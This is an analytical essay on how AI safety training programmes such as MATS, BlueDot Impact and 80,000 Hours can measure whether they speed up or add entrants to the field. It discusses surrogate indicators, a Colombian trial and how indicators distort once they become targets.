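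Ryan Kidd wrote in 2026 that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to ensure that every hire is someone who would otherwise have stayed out. He argued that the best applicants would go straight to an established safety organisation if they could, because MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a full-time job there. That is a good reason to think most fellows couldn't have got such a job immediately. It doesn't show whether they would have needed another three months or three years, and the fellowship itself takes up some of that time.

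MATS has released figures on how much sooner its alumni published papers, but not on how much sooner they got jobs. In its 2024 alumni survey, 10% of respondents said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. If we guess that the first group gained nine months on average and the second gained three and a half, the average gain across all respondents is about 1.4 months.

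These figures and the 78% from the last section, whose papers might not exist without MATS, add up to 102%, so they look like rounded shares for alternative answers to one question. If so, alumni credited MATS, at least tentatively, with additional papers about three times as often as with earlier ones, even though speed is MATS's main goal. But earlier publication doesn't always lead to an earlier job.

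Founders' accounts differ in the same way. Hobbhahn credits MATS with Apollo Research's existence. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, said something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

BlueDot Impact doesn't estimate how much sooner its 2022 course got the 85 keen applicants into roles. A gain of six months each would add about 43 person-years, and two years each would add 170. The 20 who, by its account, would otherwise have stayed out would add 100 person-years if each stayed for five years. Which group adds more therefore depends on how much time the 85 gained, which nobody has measured.

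Applicants' stated plans don't reliably show whether a course led to earlier entry or additional entry. Without the course, a keen applicant might have given up, and someone with no interest in 2022 might still have entered the field in 2026 after reading about AI in the news. BlueDot's claim about the 20 concerns only 2024, so it could be true even if all of them would have entered later without the course.

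### Testing "how much sooner"

To say how much time a programme saved them, alumni have to guess when they would have been hired without it. Evidence from job training suggests that people are bad at a similar task. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox compared participants' opinions of a large American training programme with estimates of its effect from a randomised experiment, and found that the two were unrelated. Participants' opinions did vary with how much help they had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had improved since before the programme.

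If AI safety alumni judge programmes in the same way, those who graduate into a hiring boom will give their programme too much credit. Claims about months saved seem harder to get right than a general opinion of whether a programme helped, though Smith and colleagues didn't study such claims.

A programme could check its alumni's claims against the start dates of applicants who narrowly missed a place. Suppose that 40 of 100 fellows have entered the field three years after admission. Thirty say they entered six months sooner than they otherwise would have, which makes 15 person-years. The other ten say they would not have entered by now without the programme, and they have worked for 18 months each, which makes another 15. Together they claim 30 person-years. If the area between the two groups' entry curves is only 12 person-years, the fellows have probably overestimated the programme's effect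 by a factor of two and a half. Some of the near-miss applicants will have joined other programmes, so the fellows should consider those alternatives when estimating what they would otherwise have done.

This test needs accurate start dates, because an error of six months in either group could be larger than the effect. It also checks only the total, so if one fellow overstates the benefit by a year and another understates it by a year, the errors cancel out.

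### What a year gained is worth

The value of earlier entry depends partly on when one expects advanced AI to arrive. If AGI is only a few years away, as Kidd expects, someone who would have entered the field on their own in four years may arrive too late to help, so getting them to enter now is almost as good as recruiting someone new.

Duffy and Parmar similarly describe overdiagnosis as a lead time longer than the patient's remaining life. Brentnall and colleagues estimated that when screening finds cancer in a man of 50, there is a 16% chance that it would not otherwise have been diagnosed within 15 years. For a man of 80 the chance is 58%, because he is much more likely to die of something else first. Likewise, if a course leads someone to enter the field three years earlier, but useful work will be possible for only two more years, that person is effectively an additional entrant.

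If useful work continues for decades, additional entry matters much more. One additional person who enters now and stays for 20 years adds as much working time as 20 people who each enter a year earlier. The table compares the two invented courses, assuming that everyone who enters stays and that the gaps remain at one and ten points after year four.

| Years of useful work left after admission | Person-years gained per 100, fast course | Person-years gained per 100, slow course |
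|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 10 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 30 |
| 10 | 32.5 | 70 |
| 20 | 42.5 | 170 |

The fast course is better for anyone who expects less than about six years. A donor who is unsure should average the gains, weighted by the probability of each timeline. With a 50% chance of four years and a 50% chance of 20, the fast course gains an average of 34.5 person-years and the slow one gains 90. The fast course would gain more only if the donor put the chance of four years at about 89% or more.

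However, this calculation gives every year of work equal weight. A donor might think that a year of research just before AGI is worth several ordinary years, which would favour the fast course. Early entrants can also train later ones, so speed may matter even if AGI is decades away. But people who skip a degree to start sooner may be less skilled for the rest of their careers, which matters more in a longer career. If an organiser publishes both groups' entry rates for every year, donors can redo the calculation with their own expectations.

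## Early indicators that stand in for later careers

Organisers can't wait four years for those rates, because they have to choose their next participants long before then. MATS's eighth cohort finished its main programme in August 2025. By the time those fellows have had 18 months to find jobs, in February 2027, MATS will have chosen at least three more cohorts.

An *early indicator* is something an organiser can measure within weeks or months and use to predict whether a student will enter the AI safety field. A student might keep attending, say she now wants to work in the field, finish a project, apply to a research programme and win a paid place on one, all before anyone could expect her to have a job in AI safety.

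### The cost of waiting

Ryan Kidd objected to admitting MATS fellows by lottery partly because of the delay in getting results. He thinks every cohort matters, and he doesn't want to weaken one for an answer that arrives 6 to 18 months after the fellowship. He was more interested in a good short-term measure, and suggested that a panel of experts could assess each fellow's research at the end of the programme.

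One commenter on Asya Bergal's case for capacity building gave a different reason for haste, guessing that perhaps half of the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year will always lag behind the best AI systems at research. If so, the need for junior researchers will have passed before anyone can measure how many of this year's reading group members entered the field within three years. Others replied that newcomers will use the same AI systems to catch up, and that much of the field's value comes from policy and communication. The commenter accepted that the argument applies much less to that kind of work. Nobody in the exchange had data, but the argument is a reason to doubt that the people who got jobs in 2023 are a good guide to who will get them in 2028.

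The auditor replied to Kidd that urgency strengthens the case for studying past cohorts, since people admitted or narrowly rejected in 2023 or 2024 have already had time to develop careers. That answers Kidd's complaint about cost, but it doesn't tell an organiser whether this year's new syllabus is working. To judge that, the organiser can measure how often people in past cohorts who reached each step went on to get a job, then apply those rates to the steps that new participants have taken.

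### Five steps and what they predict

No AI safety course seems to have published what share of people at each step later entered the field, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Organisers can record attendance from the first session. Attendance probably separates people who will never enter the field from people who might, since few people who leave a reading group after two weeks can be keen on the subject. But organisers can also raise attendance by serving better dinners, which doesn't make participants more likely to get a job in the field.

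The closest thing to a test used application scores, which are available even earlier. Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside found no correlation between the scores that Yale's effective altruism group gave to applicants for its fellowship and how engaged the fellows later became. A commenter on *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* objected that the group could observe only the people it had admitted. Scores on the GRE, the US graduate school entrance test, usually don't predict success among admitted students either, but that doesn't show they would be useless for choosing among all applicants. When another university's group repeated the analysis, its total scores didn't predict engagement, but some of the component scores did predict how people performed.

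The same problem can make attendance look useless as a predictor. If an organiser studies only people who finished an eight-week course, nearly all of them will have attended six to eight sessions, and such small differences may predict nothing. The organiser also needs to include people who dropped out early, such as in week two.

Organisers can easily record changed intentions with a survey in the final session, but participants know by then what the organiser hopes to hear. Such a survey would also have missed most of the newcomers from BlueDot's 2022 course, because they already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied. BlueDot hasn't published how often that intention led to a job.

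A finished project is better evidence of skill, especially if someone independent grades it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* sets out a way to test whether such grades are informative. Fellows write a research plan during the programme, reviewers score it, and the analysis compares the scores with mentors' evaluations and later publications. If the scores don't track these, MATS would treat the grading as noise and reconsider whether it is worth doing. Most programmes could copy this test, but they would need to wait long enough for outcomes to appear. Only 14% of the ninth cohort had published when MATS compiled its tracker, so there were still few publications for the scores to predict.

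Applying to a further programme takes some effort, but applications are rising across the field, so more of a course's alumni would have applied even if it had no effect. Acceptance is better evidence about a person because another organisation has compared them with other candidates. However, MATS has become far harder to get into since 2022, so a place is now a much stronger sign of ability, and evaluators can infer much less from the lack of one.

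Rejection can also change what people do next. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* describes a few people who gave up on AI safety after rejections from MATS and the REMIX research programme. The post's author persisted after OpenAI twice rejected them for internships without an interview, and later worked at Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. Success stories like this can't show how common persistence is, because people who gave up are no longer around to be asked about their experience.

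A paid placement comes closest to a job, and some organisations use it as a long trial for one. But the number of placements has grown greatly. The audit cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, whereas Stephen McAleese counted only about 1,100 people in the whole field in 2025. If the field grew by 40% in a year and replaced the 10% who left, it would hire about 550 people. Even if every new hire came from a fellowship, only 22–28% of the fellows would get jobs in the field.

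This calculation is rough because the head count and growth rate are imprecise and some people do two fellowships in a year. Even if the number of hires doubled, there would be jobs for only about half of the fellows. An organiser who assumes that most people with a placement will soon have a permanent job may be relying on the experience of earlier cohorts, when far fewer fellows were competing for jobs.

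### BlueDot's 25%

BlueDot Impact's figure of 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months could be very useful, because it comes soon enough to affect decisions about the next round. But the audit found no definition, denominator or method for the figure, and without them it could mean very different things.

Suppose a course admits 1,000 people, 600 finish, 240 of those answer a survey, and 60 of them report an impactful role. That is 25% of those who answered, 10% of those who finished and 6% of those admitted. If 20 of the 60 started a short fellowship and another ten already had their job when they applied, 30 people, or 3% of those admitted, started a new job. A reader who sees only "25% of our graduates" can't tell how many people answered the survey, or how many of the roles were short fellowships or jobs people already had.

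BlueDot's other figures don't settle the matter. In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact said it had trained about 5,000 people and that around 1,000 graduates, or 20%, were in "high-impact jobs". More recently, it has said that it has trained more than 10,000 people and that "100s" now work on making AI go well, which suggests less than 10%. The number of successful alumni probably didn't fall while the number trained doubled. More likely, "high-impact jobs" covers more than "working on making AI go well", since the earlier total included people who had taken a biosecurity course.

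A comparison with the 2022 course also suggests that "impactful roles" is defined broadly. About two years after that course, 32% of the people who weren't in the field when they were admitted were working on AI safety. If 25% now get equivalent jobs within six months, that is about three-quarters of the 2022 rate in a quarter of the time. BlueDot may be attracting more experienced people, and it now introduces promising participants to hiring managers, which could speed up hiring considerably. But the 25% figure would be much less surprising if "impactful roles" includes fellowships, part-time posts or work in other fields.

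BlueDot could make the figure useful by publishing the list of roles it counts as impactful, the number of people it admitted and the number it traced. It could then check at 24 months whether those who had an impactful role at six months were still in the field, and how many of the others had joined them.

### How good is an expert's early opinion?

Kidd's panel of experts would judge people's work before the field had a chance to hire them. The best available evidence on such judgements is the set of 60 ratings that the audit cites, from an addendum to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*. An anonymous senior researcher rated 60 people they had met before 2021 on how promising each had seemed at the time and how promising each seemed now, often after searching online for what the person had done since. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings moved a lot,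 with a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten.

How bad this is depends on how widely the ratings were spread. Most fell between 5 and 8, but the researcher didn't publish the standard deviations. If both sets of ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, changes of this size would mean the early and late ratings were almost unrelated. If both standard deviations were 1.5 points, the correlation would be about 0.6, which is fairly high for ratings from a first meeting.

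The researcher warns against taking the exercise too seriously, because the "early" ratings were guesses made years later. Knowing how someone turned out could easily make a first impression seem more accurate in memory, so impressions written down at the time might have been less accurate. Nobody checked the ratings against whether people got jobs, either.

An indicator that ranks individuals poorly can still be good enough for comparing courses, because scores that are too high and too low tend to cancel in the average. With 60 people and a standard deviation of 1.37, chance errors would move the average by no more than about 0.35 points either way, 95% of the time. This works only if the errors are independent. If a panel is impressed by confident speakers, it will overrate every graduate of a course that teaches public speaking, and averaging won't remove that error.

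The addendum also gives an example of an indicator going out of date. The researcher had described the most promising group as more likely than not to be hired by an AI safety organisation. On rereading this, they suspected that they had since raised their estimate of the hiring standard, so the same rating now meant less than an even chance.

### What happened at 80,000 Hours

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has tried harder than most to build such measures, and it has been unusually open about what went wrong. For years its main measure was the number of "plan changes", meaning people who said they had changed their career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Staff then scored each change by how much difference they thought it would make. In notes to its 2018 review, it gives examples of typical scores.

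| Score | Typical change |
|---|---|
| 1 | Switching to a more useful degree, with an uncertain result |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety |
| 100 | Moving into a promising job in a priority area, such as research on AI strategy |

Two changes worth 10 and one worth 1 made 21 points. The scale also went up to 1,000 and included negative scores.

The points were already forecasts of people's later careers. A score of 10 often meant that someone had roughly a 10% chance of reaching a position worth 100, so ten graduate students counted for as much as one person already in such a position. Staff lowered the score if someone didn't follow through, and they gave fewer points for changes that were still mostly promises. This is a sensible way to combine people at different stages, as long as about one in ten of the students reaches such a position.

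In 2019, Ajeya Cotra of Coefficient Giving contacted some of the people whose career changes had scored highest and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave 80,000 Hours much less credit than it had given itself in its review. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated 80,000 Hours' effect on the tracked changes by a factor of two. When 80,000 Hours rechecked its records, five changes that had scored 100 or more no longer met its standard. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours calls this the most important mistake it discovered that year and says it had been too ready to believe that career changes are easy to cause, especially among people who already had ties to effective altruism.

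80,000 Hours spent about a year of one full-time staff member's time on two replacements. One is a set of in-depth case studies of the most valuable changes. The person who ran its impact evaluation until 2022 called this the closest it has come to a single good measure, but also wrote that it "lags by years" and takes hundreds of hours to compile. Staff often disagree about the same case, and the same person may score it differently on another day. Most of the case studies rely on staff asking people how much 80,000 Hours helped them, which encourages polite answers.

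The other replacement, the *criteria-based plan change*, was meant to be quicker and more consistent. To meet the criteria, someone must have taken a different job or graduate course and estimate at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them (26%) met the criteria. Staff who read the answers thought 19 looked most impressive and another 69 looked moderately impressive.

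Those 19 are 7% of the 266. If that proportion holds, the quick count is a good guide to the changes 80,000 Hours cares about most. But if an advertising campaign brought in another 200 people who made modest changes, the count would rise by three-quarters while the number of impressive cases would hardly change. 80,000 Hours staff have acknowledged that they don't know how well the quick count stands in for the case studies. They also found it "still laggy". A simple rule saves staff time, but it doesn't make anyone change jobs sooner.

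The 26% figure is not the share of readers who changed careers. 80,000 Hours advertised the survey widely, but it also emailed everyone it had advised, people whose plan changes it had already scored, and people who had said it helped them get a specific job. Team leaders sent personal messages to people their programmes had affected. This is a good way to find success stories, but it makes the count depend on how hard staff look for them.

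The number of career changes a survey records can depend on web design. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours removed the newsletter sign-up from its homepage, and new subscriptions fell by about 40% for eight months. People who change their plans are much more likely to fill in its impact survey if they subscribe to the newsletter, so 80,000 Hours may have recorded fewer career changes even if it caused just as many.

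The former head of evaluation concluded that no single figure should be treated the way a company treats revenue. They preferred to weigh several sources, including outside surveys and data on service use, according to the weaknesses of each. That seems right for judging an organisation with many activities. A single course comparing two versions of its syllabus can use a more precise method.

### When an indicator can replace the outcome

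Doctors have long faced a similar problem. In a talk, David Rhys Bernard, who studied the subject as a PhD candidate at the Paris School of Economics, gives the example of cancer surgery. Researchers measure how much an operation shrinks a tumour, use other data to find how tumour size relates to mortality, and combine the two to estimate how much longer patients will live. This works if the operation affects survival only by shrinking the tumour.

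A course usually affects careers in several ways. It might help people get into a research programme, introduce them to an employer or help them avoid a bad career choice. Economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed the *surrogate index* for such cases. It combines several short-term results into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

It uses two sets of data. For an AI safety course, one would cover people from past years whose early steps and later careers are both known, whether or not they took the course. The other would cover new participants and a comparison group, ideally created by lottery, whose early steps are known but whose careers lie in the future. The organiser then

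1. uses the past data to estimate the chance of entry for people with each combination of early steps and background,
2. applies those chances to everyone in the new data, and
3. subtracts the average predicted chance in the comparison group from the average among participants.

The prediction is reliable only under demanding assumptions, including that the course affects whether people enter the field only through the steps the organiser records. If a participant meets someone through the course who hires them two years later, the prediction will miss that effect.

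Using an index of early steps to predict who later enters the field assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both the steps and entry. Determination probably does, because determined people finish more projects and also get more jobs. If a course extends its deadline so that less determined people also finish, the index will predict jobs for them that they won't get, because it is based on past finishers, who often found jobs.

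Finally, the link between early steps and entry into the field has to be the same for the new cohort as for past ones. This is probably the hardest assumption to defend for AI safety, since the job market and the competition for places are changing fast.

### A test in Colombia

Bernard tested the method on two randomised trials in Colombia that paid school students to stay in education. In San Cristóbal, one group received $30 every two months if they were enrolled in school. Another received $20, plus $50 at the start of each school year. In Suba, students received the $20 payments and a further $300 if they enrolled in tertiary education. The final results came from 2016, 12 years after the programme began.

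Bernard used San Cristóbal to learn how earlier results predicted later ones, then applied this to the students in Suba to predict the effect there without using their final results. He compared the prediction with the effect estimated from the actual final results, then repeated the test with the two places swapped. The predictions always fell within the 95% confidence interval of the actual estimate, and were often close to its middle.

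Bernard's estimates became much worse when he left out some of the early results. Using only secondary school enrolment from 2006 to 2008, the method predicted almost no effect in Suba, far from the true figure. Adding whether students had repeated a year or dropped out didn't help, and adding whether they had finished school helped only slightly. Almost all of the method's accuracy came from data on who had enrolled in tertiary education by 2012, which is unsurprising because the outcome was tertiary enrolment or graduation by 2016. Bernard concluded that the method worked over four or five years but did not work well over about ten.

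A discussant pointed out that two of the three payment schemes had roughly no long-term effect. A method can get those two right by predicting no effect, so only the Suba scheme was much of a test.

The variables that failed in Colombia resemble attendance, while the one that succeeded resembles a paid placement. If the same pattern holds for AI safety courses and reading groups, an organiser who wants to predict jobs two years after a reading group should probably wait a few months to see who gets onto a research programme, even though attendance data is available immediately. However, the Colombian students were deciding whether to stay in education and were not competing for one of a few hundred jobs.

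### An example with an AI safety course

Suppose an organiser looks up everyone from several old cohorts and groups them by the furthest step they had taken six months after admission. Of those who had taken no further step, 5% entered the field within two years, compared with 25% of those who had joined an unpaid research programme and 60% of those who had a paid placement.

The organiser now has a new cohort and a comparison group, both admitted or rejected by lottery six months ago.

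| Furthest step after six months | Past entry within two years | New participants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further step | 5% | 50% | 70% |
| Research programme | 25% | 35% | 22% |
| Paid placement | 60% | 15% | 8% |
| Predicted entry within two years | – | 20.3% | 13.8% |

For the participants, the prediction is 50% × 5% + 35% × 25% + 15% × 60%, or 20.3%. The same calculation gives 13.8% for the comparison group, so the predicted gain from the course is 6.5 percentage points. The organiser has this estimate 18 months before the two-year results.

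The method also needs fewer people. If the organiser measures actual entry, they would need about 530 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6.5 points. With predicted entry they would need only about 116, because the prediction leaves out much of the luck in who gets a job. But this assumes that the organiser knows the past rates exactly. If the 60% comes from 12 entrants among 20 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, and that uncertainty alone means the gain could be anywhere from 5.0 to 7.7 points.

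Suppose competition has grown, and only 12% of people in research programmes and 45% of people with placements will enter within two years. The participants' true rate is then 13.5% and the comparison group's is 9.7%, so the gain is 3.7 points instead of 6.5. A comparison group usually protects against changes like this because it faces the same job market, but it can't here because the organiser is still using the old market's rates to predict both groups' careers.

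Such a fall is plausible because the employers and funders MATS interviewed described very selective hiring. MATS attributes this to a shortage of senior people who can supervise juniors, and also argues that AI automation is raising the standard for human contributions. A large rise in funding could push the rates up again, though perhaps not soon, since training supervisors takes years.

The estimate can also be wrong in a stable job market. In the example, the course gets an extra 13% of its participants into research programmes and an extra 7% into placements. Suppose these extra people are less prepared than those who would have got there anyway, and enter at rates of 10% and 30% instead of 25% and 60%. The participants' true rate is then 16.2%, and the gain is 2.4 points. The estimate can also be too low. If the course tells people who take no further step about jobs they hadn't heard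 of, and 8% of them enter instead of 5%, the gain is 8 points.

### What happens when an indicator becomes a target

One commenter on the audit thought programmes shouldn't spend money on impact analysts. They proposed choosing a short-term performance measure and hiring a relentless product manager with an incentive to improve it. That would certainly improve the measure, but not necessarily the outcomes it stands in for. For example, a manager rewarded for applications to further programmes could give everyone half an hour in the last session to fill in an application form, which might double applications without any more people getting a place.

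80,000 Hours had a milder version of this problem. In 2017 it aimed to triple its plan-change points in a year while also concentrating on changes worth 10 points each. Those changes take one to three years, and the projects it had planned were better suited to producing changes worth 1 point. Staff had to drop the target halfway through the year. They later thought they should have switched sooner from improving the general career guide to producing specialist material for people who might make larger changes.

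Targets also make definitions more important. In the same 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot said it planned to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles that year. Without a fixed list of such roles, staff could come closer to the target by counting doubtful cases, even in good faith.

Standards can also become stricter over time. In 2018, staff at 80,000 Hours gradually became stricter about what deserved a score of 10, and they estimated that this made their count about 20% too low, so they wrote a scoring guide with many examples. To check for drift, an organiser can also mix a few old cases, without dates, into each new batch. If a project that passed in 2024 fails in 2026, the standard has become stricter.

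It helps if the people who record an indicator are not the ones trying to improve it. Organisers should also keep at least one indicator that nobody at the programme controls, such as acceptance by an outside fellowship.

### Checking the prediction every year

Each prediction can be checked when its cohort reaches two years. The organiser should have saved it with a date and the past rates behind it, and should now look up everyone in both groups, those with placements and those in research programmes. Each group needs its own comparison because errors can cancel out in the total. A high entry rate among people with placements might hide a sharp fall among people in research programmes.

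The organiser should therefore compare entry rates at each step, first with the old rates and then between participants and the comparison group. Suppose 25% of people in research programmes used to enter the field. If the rate is now 12% in both groups, the link between joining a programme and entering the field has weakened for everyone. If it is still 25% in the comparison group but 15% among participants, the course is probably getting people onto programmes before they are ready.

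Most courses are too small to detect a change in entry rates from one cohort. If 15 people in a cohort of 100 get paid placements, a drop in their entry rate from 60% to 45% is a difference of about two people. Several courses could pool their results if they recorded the same steps at the same time after admission. A single course could combine two or three years of results, but it would notice a change later. Checking entry at 12 months as well gives an earlier warning, especially for people with placements, who should be among the first to get jobs.

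Until the results of the newest check arrive, the organiser can publish predictions based on more than one set of rates. In the example, a donor would see a predicted gain of 6.5 points if the old rates still hold and 3.7 if competition has lowered them. The donor could then decide whether the course is worth funding at the lower figure.
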